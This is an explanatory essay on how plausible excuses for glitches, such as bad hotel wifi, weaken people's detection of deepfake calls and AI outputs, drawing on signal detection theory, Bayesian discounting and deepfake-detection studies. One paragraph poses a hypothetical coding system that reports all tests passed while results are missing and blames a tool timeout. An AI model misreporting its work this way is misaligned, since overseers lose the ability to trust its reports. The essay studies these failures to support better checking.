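# How a Plausible Excuse for Glitches and Odd Behaviour Weakens Human Checks on AI Outputs

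## What does a cover story do to a check?

People often judge whether a caller, a video or a message is genuine by looking for faults, such as a voice with the wrong rhythm or a face that moves oddly. A cover story gives such a fault an innocent explanation. Suppose a company's accountant takes a video call from the finance director, who is travelling. The director's face freezes, then smears as it turns, and the director apologises for the hotel wifi. This ordinary excuse may well be true, but an impostor using face-swapping software could also give it, so the accountant has to decide how much weight to give the smear.

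Live face swaps fail in ways that resemble a bad video connection. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, list flicker, errors along the edge of the swapped region, an identity that drifts when the head turns far to one side, and trouble when something passes in front of the face. Swapping also adds delay. When they asked people to perform gestures on camera, genuine callers took a median of 3.1 seconds to pass the software's check, against 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for callers using the two swap tools. The extra 0.5 to 0.9 seconds is about the lag people would expect from a hotel internet connection.

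People struggle to spot AI-manipulated clips even before anyone offers an excuse for the glitches. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged the same 22 clips, 12 of which were AI-manipulated. The undergraduates got 55% right and the specialists got 52%. Calling every clip fake would have scored 54.5%.

### Faults, pretexts and cover stories

The accountant's task is authentication, which means deciding whether a person, message or output comes from the source it claims and is what it claims to be. The definitions that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects from its own standards cover both the identity of a person or device and the source and integrity of information. One definition in NIST's *authenticity* entry joins two properties, "being genuine and being able to be verified and trusted". On a bad line, the director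 may be genuine but impossible to verify for the length of that call.

A degraded signal is speech, video, text or behaviour that reaches the checker with noise, gaps, errors or oddities. An artifact is a visible or audible trace of the process that generated a piece of synthetic media. Generators leave artifacts because they work by estimation. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) explains that a deepfake model has to estimate a face's shape, motion, lighting and texture, then match the sound to the picture. Viewers can easily notice some of the resulting errors, but only software can find others. The same study distinguishes deepfake video from distorted video, which someone has degraded without a generative model. So a degraded signal need not contain artifacts, and a fake sent over a poor connection will have both kinds of fault. The smear on the director's face could come from a failed face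 swap or from lost data.

A social engineer (someone who manipulates people to get money or access) uses a pretext to make a request seem normal. Verizon's *How to protect your organization from a pretexting attack* calls it "the scenario or story the attacker invents". If the director is an impostor, the pretext might be that a supplier needs paying today and the director is away from the office. A cover story is narrower because it only explains a fault, and it can be true, since real directors do sometimes stay in hotels with bad wifi.

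No one has to say the cover story aloud, either. The accountant will infer the same explanation from a hotel room in the background, a "poor connection" icon, or knowing that the director is abroad. An impostor who knows the director's travel plans can choose a day when the director is away. The pretext then also serves as the cover story, because the trip explains both the odd request and the odd picture.

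Live contact gives the impostor a further advantage. A scammer on a call can see that the accountant is doubtful and then blame the wifi, rather than having to guess in advance what will look wrong, as in an email. Verizon's annual breach report, as quoted by TechTarget, uses "pretexting" for attacks in which someone interacts with the victim in real time, unlike ordinary phishing.

### Masking, explaining away and test avoidance

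A poor signal can help an impostor in three ways, and they call for different responses.

Masking happens when noise keeps the checker from perceiving the artifact. If the director's picture arrives as a handful of coarse blocks, the edge where a swapped face meets the neck is lost, however closely the accountant looks. The evidence of masking is good for software detectors. *DiffFake* (2025) attributes detectors' poorer performance on heavily compressed video to compression largely destroying the important artifacts. *Reality Perception Gap* found that after ten rounds of social media compression, the mix of coarse and fine detail in a generated frame was closer to that of a real frame than to that of the generator's original output. WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine detail, fell to chance within five rounds. Human eyes use different cues, so these results do not settle how much people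 lose. Masking can happen without a cover story, though a cover story may persuade the accountant to carry on despite such a poor picture.

A checker who explains away a fault has still noticed it. The accountant sees the smear and would normally hold it against the caller, but bad wifi accounts for it, so the suspicion subsides. This is reasonable, because when a symptom has two possible causes, learning that one is present reduces the support the symptom gives to the other. How far suspicion should fall depends on how common bad connections and impostors are, and on how well each explains this particular smear. The danger is that it can fall too far. Canham, in *Deepfake Social Engineering*, cites earlier research in which people were more likely to "explain away" inconsistencies when the pretext made sense to them or fitted their job. Canham adds that people more readily justify odd behaviour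 in someone they believe they know, as an accountant might with a familiar director. The paper is a framework for security practitioners and does not test these effects itself.

In test avoidance, the person being checked uses the excuse to avoid the check entirely. Suppose the accountant asks the director to turn fully sideways, a pose that is hard to fake with a face swap. The director says the connection is about to drop and switches to audio, so the accountant has no picture to judge. Canham describes the same bind in online romance scams, where a scammer whose victim asks for a video chat must either be discovered or give a "credible cover story" for not having one. In another of Canham's examples, an employee says they can't complete a verification step because their security fob fell in the toilet, and that they would rather the boss didn't find out. That excuse works through sympathy,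 and it is hard to hold against anyone because an honest employee in that situation would say the same thing.

All of this can happen within a minute or two on a single call. A company that later finds it has paid an impostor will know only that the accountant did not reject the call. To find out whether its staff cannot see the faults or have stopped acting on them, it needs to measure the two separately.

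### Measuring the difference

Signal detection theory describes how people sort two kinds of thing on imperfect evidence. Psychologists first used it to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) mentions lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among the theory's uses. Applied to calls, the theory assumes that each caller raises some amount of suspicion in the checker. Fakes raise more on average, but the two groups overlap because some genuine callers look very suspicious and some fakes look fine. The checker says "fake" whenever suspicion passes a threshold.

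Two rates describe the outcome. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine callers that the checker flags by mistake. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* scores people's judgments of cash in the same way, with a forged note called fake as a hit and a good note called fake as a false alarm. From H and F come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

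c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z gives the point on a bell curve that has a given percentage of the curve's area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that fake callers arouse and the average that genuine callers arouse. When d′ is zero, the checker cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the checker's threshold relative to the neutral midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the checker demands more evidence before saying "fake" and so lets more callers through, while a negative c means the checker says "fake" more readily. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses these meanings. Sensitivity and criterion can change separately. For example,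 the wording of a judge's instructions on reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

The figures below are invented because no published experiment appears to vary both the quality of the signal and the presence of an excuse.

| Condition | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Fakes missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
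| Clean signal | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 | 20 |
| Masking | 65% | 35% | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.77 | 0 | 35 |
| Accepted excuse | 63% | 9% | 0.33 | −1.34 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 37 |

With a clean signal, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68, and the criterion is neutral. Masking and the accepted excuse let through almost the same number of fakes, 35 and 37 in a hundred, but they differ in false alarms. Under masking, the checker is worse at telling fakes from genuine callers, so they also wrongly flag 35 genuine callers in a hundred. A checker who has accepted the excuse wrongly flags only 9, because they can tell the two apart as well as ever but are less willing to act on what they see.

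Telling staff to be more suspicious is a poor remedy for masking. With d′ at 0.77, a checker would have to flag about 53% of genuine callers to catch 80% of fakes again. The checker needs better evidence, from a clearer picture or from an out-of-band check, meaning verification through a separate channel that the caller did not supply. With the accepted excuse, by contrast, moving the threshold back to neutral is enough to restore roughly 80% hits and 20% false alarms. A sharper picture would help less, unless it also removed the excuse.

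Mistaking a loss of sensitivity for a shift in criterion, or the reverse, is a known hazard in industry. Quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion. Remedies based on that diagnosis would fail if the inspectors were actually losing sensitivity. In *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023) report both patterns with deepfakes, though in conditions that involved no excuse. Noisy video lowered sensitivity (d′) with no significant change in criterion (c), while making fakes rare raised c with no significant change in d′.

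Overall accuracy is a bad guide to the excuse's effect. If half of all callers are fake, the checker in the invented case is right 80% of the time with a clean signal and 77% of the time after accepting the excuse, which looks like a minor drop. If only one caller in a hundred is fake, accuracy rises from 80% to about 91%, because nearly all callers are genuine and the checker now wrongly flags fewer of them. A manager who counted correct verdicts would record an improvement even though the share of fakes getting through had nearly doubled. Testing staff with fakes alone is just as unhelpful, because it gives H but not F, and both d′ and c depend on F.

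In practice, the mechanisms match the measures less closely than in the table. Explaining away changes c alone only if the excuse lowers suspicion of all callers by about the same amount. If the smear was the accountant's best clue and the excuse leads the accountant to ignore smears altogether, d′ falls too, and the results start to look like masking even though the accountant saw everything. Test avoidance produces no verdict to score because the caller has escaped the test, so a company that analysed only completed checks would miss it entirely.

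### The AI outputs at issue

The most familiar case is a cloned voice or face, where a person or program speaks through someone else's likeness. Another is a chatbot that poses as a person. Canham counts text-based chatbots as synthetic media, alongside audio and video deepfakes. Their faults include missed references, strange phrasing and answers that ignore the question. Tiredness or a weak grasp of the language is a plausible excuse for most of these.

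The remaining case is the work and reports of AI systems that don't hide that they are AI. Here the overseer, the person responsible for judging whether a system's behaviour or output is acceptable, usually knows which system produced the output. The overseer still has to settle the other half of authentication, which is whether the output is what it is presented as. A coding system might report that all its tests passed, but with some results missing from the log and a note that a tool timed out. The note is plausible because tools do time out. The overseer is then in much the same position as the accountant. A hit now means flagging a bad output, and a false alarm means flagging a sound one. But there may be no impostor, and the explanation may come from the same system whose conduct is in doubt. There may also be no need for anyone to offer an explanation, because an overseer who has watched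 a system glitch many times already has an innocent one for the next oddity.

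## When is it reasonable to accept the excuse?

Most glitches on video calls have innocent causes, so an accountant who treated every frozen face as an attack would nearly always be wrong. Accepting an excuse can be reasonable, depending largely on who gave it and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How much suspicion a glitch deserves

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a caller is fake are the probability of a fake divided by the probability of a genuine caller, and the rule multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

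odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × P(evidence | fake) / P(evidence | genuine)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(glitch | fake) is the share of fake calls on which a glitch appears. How much a glitch should change the accountant's suspicion depends only on the ratio between this share and the share for genuine calls. If glitches appeared on 90% of both fake and genuine calls, a glitch would give the accountant no reason to think differently about the caller.

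The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose that one in a hundred callers who ask the accountant for a payment is an impostor using a face swap, and that glitches appear on 62% of fake calls and 5% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 calls, 62 of the 100 fake ones and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones would glitch. So 62 of the 557 calls with a glitch would be fake, or about 11%. The likelihood ratio is 62/5, or 12.4, so a glitch moves the odds that a call is fake from 1:99 to 12.4:99, which is the same 11%.

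After the glitch, an impostor is eleven times as likely as before, but the odds are still eight to one that the director is real.

### How a bad line explains a glitch away

Now suppose the accountant learns that the line is bad. In the 1970s the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed a principle for such cases as part of attribution theory, the study of how people explain events and each other's behaviour. Kelley wrote that a cause's role is "discounted if other causes are also present" (quoted in Pirok, 1983, *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*). Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, connect this principle with Kelley's view that people learn from experience how causes combine, including when any one of several would be enough to produce an effect.

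The computer scientist Judea Pearl later expressed explaining away in the mathematics of probability. In his example, retold in *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013), a man learns that his burglar alarm has sounded and suspects a break-in. He then hears of an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, and concludes that there was probably no burglary. Earthquakes and burglaries are unrelated, and learning of one makes the other less likely only because the alarm rang and something must have set it off.

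In the accountant's case, suppose a colleague staying at the same hotel has been complaining about the wifi all morning. On a line that bad, 60% of genuine calls glitch. Fake calls glitch more often because either the line or the face-swap software can cause a fault. If the software alone causes a visible fault 60% of the time, a fake call stays clean only when neither causes one, which is 40% of 40%, or 16%. The other 84% glitch. (The earlier figure of 62% comes from the same calculation, with ordinary line faults at 5% instead of 60%.) Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, call this way of combining separate causes the "noisy-or" and describe it as the most widely used rule for such problems.

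The likelihood ratio is now 84/60, or 1.4, and the probability of a fake is about 1.4%. The bad line removes nearly all the suspicion the glitch created.

The bad line has not made the caller any more trustworthy than before the call, though. Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish two effects that psychologists often conflate. Belief in a cause may fall back to where it stood before the effect appeared, or it may fall lower still. In this example, nothing can justify a figure below the original 1%. A bad line makes the glitch nearly worthless as evidence, so the accountant should end up about where they started. An accountant who ends the call reassured about the director because the smear "turned out to be the wifi" has lowered their suspicion too far.

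The calculation also depends on the excuse fitting the fault. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the exact condition under which one cause explains another away, which is that its presence lowers the other's likelihood ratio. The bad line does this here by lowering the ratio from 12.4 to 1.4. When an effect needs both causes at once, learning of one can make the other more likely. Suppose the picture stutters and the director briefly has somebody else's jaw. A poor connection may well have disrupted the face-swap software, but it does not excuse the fault, because it would not put a stranger's jaw on a genuine caller.

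The example also assumes that impostors are no more likely than genuine callers to call on a bad line, but an impostor can choose a bad line or imitate one. If impostors used bad lines three times as often as genuine callers, a bad line would be evidence of an impostor, and the probability that the caller was one would be about 4% instead of 1.4%. Even with proof that the connection was poor, the accountant would therefore still need to ask why.

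### When the caller supplies the excuse

Usually there is no colleague in the hotel who can confirm the excuse. When the director says "sorry, the wifi here is terrible", the accountant has only the caller's word for it.

When the caller blames the line, that is also evidence. Suppose that when a call glitches, 80% of impostors blame the line and 30% of genuine callers do. The likelihood ratio is 80/30, or about 2.7, which raises the odds that the caller is fake from 12.4:99 to about 33:99. The probability therefore rises from about 11% to 25%, whereas a confirmed bad line would have almost removed the accountant's reason for suspicion.

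An excuse that the caller supplies should raise suspicion if impostors offer it more often than honest people do in the same situation. If both groups offer it equally often, the accountant's suspicion should stay at 11%. It should fall only if honest callers offer the excuse more often, and for it to fall to 1.4%, they would have to offer it about nine times as often as impostors. That is hard to believe, because impostors can make the excuse as easily as honest callers can.

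The 80% and 30% are guesses, and the true rates could be closer together. Honest people frequently apologise for their wifi, often because the software has just warned them about it. But callers don't usually see their own picture as it arrives at the other end, so it is a little odd for them to apologise for a smear that nobody has mentioned. An impostor who knows the software's weak points has more reason to do so.

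One impostor in a hundred callers is also a high rate for most offices. The table repeats the calculation for a company where one caller in ten thousand is an impostor.

| What the accountant knows | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of a fake if 1 caller in 100 is fake | Chance of a fake if 1 caller in 10,000 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| The picture glitched | 12.4 | 11% | 0.12% |
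| It glitched on a line confirmed to be bad | 1.4 | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| It glitched and the caller blamed the line | 33 | 25% | 0.33% |

The excuse shifts suspicion in the same direction in both companies. But in the second, even callers who glitch and blame the wifi are genuine more than 99% of the time, so staff who learn from experience will conclude that the excuse is nearly always true.

### Do people discount by the right amount?

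Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people discount too much, too little or about correctly. Part of the problem was how studies measured discounting. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe an earlier review by McClure, who objected to studies that asked people to mark a single scale with "person" at one end and "situation" at the other. On such a scale, giving more weight to the situation automatically gives less to the person. Many discounting effects disappeared once researchers stopped using this kind of scale.

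Better-designed experiments do find discounting. In one that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, Morris and Larrick gave people an essay supporting Fidel Castro. The readers knew there was a 50% chance that the writer had been free to choose a side. Otherwise the writer had been assigned one, with for and against equally likely. When readers learned that the writer had been assigned a side, they believed less strongly that the writer personally favoured Castro. Across the wider literature, however, Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people often but not always discount in this way, and typically by less than Bayes' rule requires.

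Some of the most awkward results come from Rottman and Hastie (2015), *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* Earlier studies had mostly described in words how two things cause a third, without conveying how strongly. Rottman and Hastie let 51 undergraduates learn the strengths by watching 32 cases, one at a time, and paid them for each correct answer. The students then estimated how likely one cause was, given that the effect had occurred. Their estimates should have fallen from 71% when they knew nothing about the other cause to 60% when they knew it was present. Instead, their average estimate rose from 59% to 70%.

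Hesitation may account for some of that reversal, since people tend to answer near 50% when a piece of information is missing. Comparing only the cases where the students knew whether the other cause was present avoids this problem. When they knew it was absent, the right answer was 100%, because only the first cause could have produced the effect. On average they said 69%, almost exactly what they said when the other cause was present.

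A second experiment used quantities that varied from 0 to 100 instead of simple highs and lows. People did explain away, but the adjustment was at most about half the correct size. Only 5 of the 50 participants adjusted by more than the correct amount.

Time pressure does not seem to cause this error. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, reused the case frequencies from the first of those experiments and set deadlines of 6, 9 or 20 seconds. Estimates for one cause should have fallen by 11.4 percentage points when the other cause was present, but they rose by about 4.9, and the deadline had no effect on the error. The error was also not linked to low confidence, so people who make it may not feel any doubt that would prompt them to check their judgement.

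Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, propose that people reason about causes by imagining a few concrete situations rather than by calculating. On this account, people start from a situation in which everything is present or everything is absent, then change one detail at a time. Because they imagine only a dozen or so situations, the starting points have too much influence on their judgment. Someone thinking about a glitch would begin with a case that has a fake caller, a bad line and a glitch, and so would overestimate how often fake callers and bad lines occur together. The model matched people's judgments more closely than standard causal networks did, across tasks with more than 1,700 participants. Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, call the underlying habit "rich-get-richer", meaning that the more of the connected things people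 know to be present, the more they expect the rest.

Some evidence points the other way. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, argued that people look for causes only until they have enough to explain the event, then ignore or dismiss any others. People did this less when they were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting. Stopping early seems closer to what happens on a call. Rottman and Hastie named the second cause and asked for a number, which forced people to keep that cause in mind, whereas nobody on a call asks the accountant how likely a face swap is, given the wifi.

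The size of the correct adjustment may matter too. Cruz and colleagues asked 37 people about a fictional disease that several kinds of mosquito could carry. People were not significantly more likely to answer "lower" than "the same" when learning of one bite should have reduced the probability of another by about 4 percentage points. They clearly chose "higher" when learning that a bite had not happened should have raised the probability by about 16 points. Some apparent failures to explain away may therefore occur because the correct change is too small for people to bother with. The accountant's drop from 11% to 1.4%, or about 10 points, lies between those two sizes.

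### What weak discounting does to the argument

The experiments mostly suggest that people discount too little when they learn of an innocent cause. If so, people who know for certain that the line is bad would tend to stay more suspicious than the evidence warrants. This would count against one simple version of the worry about cover stories, that an innocent cause makes people drop their suspicion faster than they should.

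The worry still applies in a different form, because the second cause in these experiments was a fact that the experimenter stated and nobody had reason to doubt, whereas a caller's excuse is only a claim. Suppose an accountant discounts half as much as they should, so that hearing about the wifi lowers their suspicion from 11% to about 6%. The accountant is too suspicious if the line is known to be bad, since the right figure is then 1.4%, but far too trusting if they have only the caller's word, since the right figure is then 25%. Weak discounting therefore does not protect people who mistake a claim for a fact. The discounting experiments do not measure how often people make that mistake.

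These studies also leave out rare causes. Rottman and Hastie's causes were each present half the time, and in the mosquito study each bite had a 70% chance. Impostors are much rarer. Rottman and Hastie say that explaining away may appear with very rare or very strong causes, which they did not test, so their results are a weak guide to how an accountant would treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of an impostor.

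Knowing an innocent explanation can improve judgment. People given a puzzle about mammograms tend to overestimate the chance that a positive result means cancer, because they neglect how rare the disease is. Ambuehl and colleagues cite work by Krynski and Tenenbaum in which people made this error less often when the puzzle mentioned that benign cysts can cause false positives. Similarly, staff who have learned from their own IT department how often hotel wifi distorts a face on video may well judge glitches better than staff who have never thought about it. The caller's excuse contains the same information, but the IT department has nothing to gain from the payment.

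### Is it better simply to trust people?

Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people ordinarily presume others are honest, either because deception does not occur to them or because they lack enough evidence of it. The theory grew out of the finding that accuracy in lie-detection studies depends heavily on how many of the statements are true, since people who lean towards belief judge more statements correctly when more of them are true. On this view, presuming honesty is reasonable because most people are honest.

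The invented example supports this. An accountant who believed every caller would be right 99% of the time. The accountant would be right 89% of the time among callers whose picture glitches, and 75% of the time among those who glitch and then blame the wifi. Even in this last, most suspicious group, believing callers is more likely to be right than doubting them.

The argument has a limit, however, because the starting odds of 1 to 99 already reflect the honesty of most callers. Someone who notices the glitch, hears the excuse and then reasons that nearly every caller is genuine is counting the same fact twice. Under truth-default theory, excuses may also do damage without anyone misjudging a probability. If people stop presuming honesty only when they have enough evidence against it, an impostor who explains each fault as it appears may keep them from ever reaching that point.

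Being usually right is also not enough when one kind of mistake costs far more than the other. Suppose the director wants $1 million sent to a new supplier, and the line is known to be bad. A 1.4% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of about $14,000, and ringing the director back on a known number takes a few minutes. Even if the bad line fully explained the glitch, the original 1% chance would still mean an expected loss of $10,000. At the company where one caller in ten thousand is fake, the expected loss on a confirmed bad line is $140, which probably still exceeds the cost of the call. The accountant should therefore ring back even when it is reasonable to believe the excuse.

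For small sums, the excuse does affect the decision. If a request is for $200, and a callback costs $20 in staff time and would catch any impostor, ringing back is worthwhile only when the chance of a fake is above 10%. If one caller in a hundred is fake, a glitch with no excuse raises the chance to 11%, just enough to justify a callback. If the accountant knows that the line is bad, the chance is only 1.4%, and paying without a callback is reasonable. If the accountant has only the caller's word for it, the chance is 25%, and the case for ringing back is stronger than if the caller had given no excuse.

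## Does a poor signal by itself hide a fake, or make people suspicious?

The accountant's sums depended on the assumptions that the accountant could see the glitch and that a glitch counts against the caller until something excuses it. A poor connection might hide the traces of a face swap, so that there is no visible glitch to excuse. It might also make every caller look odd, including the genuine ones. Researchers have found both effects, mostly in separate studies in which they asked people quite different questions.

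### What noise does to people who are looking for fakes

The most useful measurements of masking come from *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024), the published version of the deepfake experiments mentioned earlier. The researchers took 300 genuine clips of single faces and 300 deepfakes made from them, removed the sound and cut each clip to 12 seconds. They discarded fakes with glaring faults and those that looked identical to the original, so the remaining fakes had visible signs of manipulation that weren't too obvious. Most participants judged 100 clips and learned after each answer whether they were right.

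Each of five groups had about 180 people. One group watched under ordinary conditions, with no time limit and half the clips fake. Each of the other four had one added difficulty: heavily compressed video, only two seconds to see each clip, counting odd digits while watching, or a set in which only one clip in five was fake.

| Condition | Fakes flagged (H) | Genuine clips flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
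| Ordinary viewing | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Heavy compression | 66% | 40% | about 0.7 | −0.08 |
| Two-second clips | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Counting digits while watching | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| One clip in five fake | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |

The d′ of about 0.7 for compressed video follows from the two rates beside it. The paper's appendix has 4.57, which must be a slip, because it would mean almost perfect detection. (The same number appears in the next table as an effect size.)

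Compression lowered sensitivity (d′) far more than short clips or distraction did. Rarity affected the criterion (c) rather than sensitivity, and short clips also raised the criterion slightly.

When clips were compressed, people missed about 8 more of every hundred fakes and wrongly called about 12 more of every hundred genuine clips fake. If they had blamed the blur on compression and given the clips the benefit of the doubt, they would have called fewer genuine clips fake. So poor picture quality alone did not make people excuse the flaws, at least when they knew that half the clips were fake and had only the picture to judge by.

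When fakes were rare, at one in five, people missed 45% of them, though their overall accuracy works out at about 78%, up from 73%. An accountant would meet fakes far less often than that. Josephs and colleagues suggest that the effects of different conditions may add up, though they did not test any combination. An employee who hardly ever meets an impostor and is watching a poor picture would probably see fewer signs of a fake and be less ready to act on them.

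Asking more people helps less when poor video quality hides the signs of a fake than when viewers are careless. In an exploratory analysis, Josephs and colleagues took the majority verdict on each clip. It was right 84% of the time under ordinary viewing, 80% to 82% when people were rushed or distracted or when fakes were rare, and only 72% when the video was compressed. Distracted people tend to misjudge different clips, so their errors partly cancel out, but compression removes the same evidence for everyone.

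Prasad, Hadar and colleagues (2022), in *Human vs. Automatic Detection of Deepfake Videos Over Noisy Channels*, had already found that noise from a poor connection badly distracts human viewers. They asked 192 people to classify videos as genuine or fake, with and without several kinds of distortion, such as those that affect footage from a wireless surveillance camera or a video call from a moving car. Neural networks did far better than the people, classifying the distorted videos perfectly even when trained only on clean ones.

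### Enlarging the faults

Software that can find faults people miss might also be able to show people where they are. Josephs and colleagues built a system that predicts which parts of a fake face contain faults a person could notice, then exaggerates the movement there until the face ripples and warps. Another 900 people went through the same five conditions with these exaggerated fakes. Under ordinary viewing, they caught 95% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine clips. Under heavy compression, they caught 93% and wrongly flagged 6%.

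This was a best case because the experimenters exaggerated every fake and left every genuine clip alone, so the software never marked the wrong face. They also appear to have exaggerated the faults before compressing the clips. If so, the experiment shows that people can still see a badly warped face through compression, but not that software could find the original faults in a video already degraded by a poor connection.

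People did not always believe the warning, either. In a second experiment, 298 people judged whether each video was fake, saw what they took to be a computer model's opinion, and could then change their answers. One group read the opinion as a sentence, and the other saw it as a warped or unwarped face. The experimenters made the opinion correct every time. Warped faces changed people's answers more often than sentences did and led to better final answers on the harder fakes. Even so, people who saw the warped faces correctly identified only 64% of the fakes.

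Josephs and colleagues worry that viewers who get used to such obvious warnings may stop noticing subtle faults. On a live call, an accountant who already believes the hotel wifi is bad could also easily mistake a rippling face for another connection glitch.

### When nobody has mentioned fakes

All of these viewers had the advantage of knowing that they were looking for fakes. *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2024) tested people without that advantage. The researchers told 31 people, mostly in their early twenties, that the study was about how usable voice messages are, and asked them to report anything out of the ordinary. Each person then played a game over WhatsApp. A narrator sent five voice messages, each containing three claims about a country, and the player had to say which claim was false.

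One of the five messages was a deepfake of the narrator's voice. Twelve people who worked regularly with deepfakes rated its quality 3 out of 5 on average. In a trial run, the fake's background noise had differed noticeably from that of the genuine messages, so the experimenters played the same low noise behind all five.

No player questioned the fake message during the game, though one asked to hear it again before answering like everyone else. In a questionnaire after the game, before they learned the study's real purpose, 13 of the 31 players mentioned poorer sound and one described something typical of a deepfake. Once they knew that at least one message was fake, 84% correctly identified the fake.

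Masking cannot explain those 13, because they heard the fault. About a third of all participants later said they had concentrated on the content, had not thought the recording might be fraudulent, and considered the lower quality normal. Voice messages often sound bad, so in effect these participants already had an innocent explanation without anyone offering one.

This is suggestive, but weaker evidence for explaining away than it first appears. Participants described their thinking only after the game, when at least some knew they had missed a fake. Malinka and colleagues lean towards an explanation based on attention, comparing the result to the Monkey Business Illusion, which shows that people who concentrate on one thing overlook another. An excuse cannot reduce suspicion in a listener who never thinks of fraud.

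The 84% also overstates the listeners' ability to spot a fake. They had five messages from one narrator to compare, so they only had to find the odd one out. More than half said they chose the fake because it differed from the others. An accountant who gets a single muffled message from the director may have nothing to compare it with.

In a second experiment, 85 people heard pairs of recordings of the same speaker saying the same words, and knew that one recording in each pair was fake. Malinka and colleagues scored each fake on how much it resembled the real speaker's voice, how clear it sounded and how close it was acoustically to the original recording. The detection rate fell slightly as quality rose, from 88% for the worst group of fakes to 85% for the best.

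A poor signal seems to help the listener here rather than mask the fake, because only the fakes varied in quality. A noisy fake is easy to spot beside its undamaged original, whereas a bad phone line would degrade both. The participants' listening equipment also affected both recordings, so it is a closer match for a bad line. Those who wore headphones were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for those who used their device's speakers. But participants chose their own equipment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

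### Newer fakes and amateur video

These fakes are old. Josephs and colleagues took theirs from a collection released in 2019, and Malinka and colleagues expected their results to look worse with better speech software. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, March 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which poor video did not obviously make people worse at spotting fakes.

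The researchers tested 200 people and 95 automatic detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. One set came from a standard benchmark built on YouTube footage, mostly of people facing the camera. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home on their own devices, doing things like drinking coffee or opening a cupboard. The researchers then swapped the faces using publicly available tools. A hundred people judged each set, and each person saw 60 videos.

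People were right about 74.3% of the benchmark videos and 78.4% of the home videos. The detectors averaged 61.0% on the benchmark and 53.7% on the home videos, where guessing would have scored 50%.

So people coped with poor video but detection software did not, which is nearly the reverse of what Prasad and colleagues found. The timing of the damage probably explains part of the difference. Prasad and colleagues and Josephs and colleagues damaged finished videos, so the noise degraded the artifacts along with everything else. In the home videos, the bad light, odd angles and half-hidden faces were there before the swap, so the face-swapping software had to work with them and may have made more visible mistakes.

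That explanation is a guess, and one of the researchers' own examples goes against it. A US judge asked them for a deepfake of a video in which the judge was chopping wood. The camera moved and zoomed, and the face was small and, in some frames, only partly visible. The fakes they made from this footage were hard for both people and detectors to recognise.

The studies also used different fakes and different participants, so a gap of a few percentage points between their viewers means little. The gap between the detectors is much too large to dismiss for those reasons. Postiglione and colleagues had trained their detectors on three existing collections of deepfakes, and they attribute much of the failure to how little the home videos resembled that training material. The networks in the 2022 study had to deal with unfamiliar noise, but perhaps not with unfamiliar kinds of video. A detector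 that copes well with noise can still fail badly on unfamiliar footage. *DiffFake* and *Reality Perception Gap* found that compression can defeat detectors too, so the perfect scores of 2022 are a poor guide to how a detector would do on a live call.

Ordinary variation in video quality was only weakly related to whether people correctly judged a video as real or fake. Postiglione and colleagues measured 20 features of each video, including blur, brightness, contrast and face size. Together, these accounted for about 10% of the variation in human accuracy on the benchmark and 6% on the home videos. Larger faces and less visual noise helped people on the benchmark, but neither had a clear effect on the home videos. Blur had no clear effect on either set.

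More worryingly, when people's pooled verdict on a video was confidently wrong, they had usually mistaken a fake for a genuine video (14 of the 19 such errors on the benchmark and all 8 on the home videos). The detectors' pooled verdicts were confidently wrong only 8 times, and each time they called a genuine video fake. Averaging people's pooled verdicts with the detectors' removed all of these confident errors but did not raise accuracy on the home videos, where people's pooled verdicts were already right 93% of the time.

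On the home videos, people were also less confident when they were wrong, averaging 77% compared with 90% when they were right, on a scale where 50% means a guess. An accountant who feels unsure about a caller therefore has a reason to check further. But people were overconfident specifically when they judged a video to be real, so an accountant fooled by an impostor may not feel unsure enough to check.

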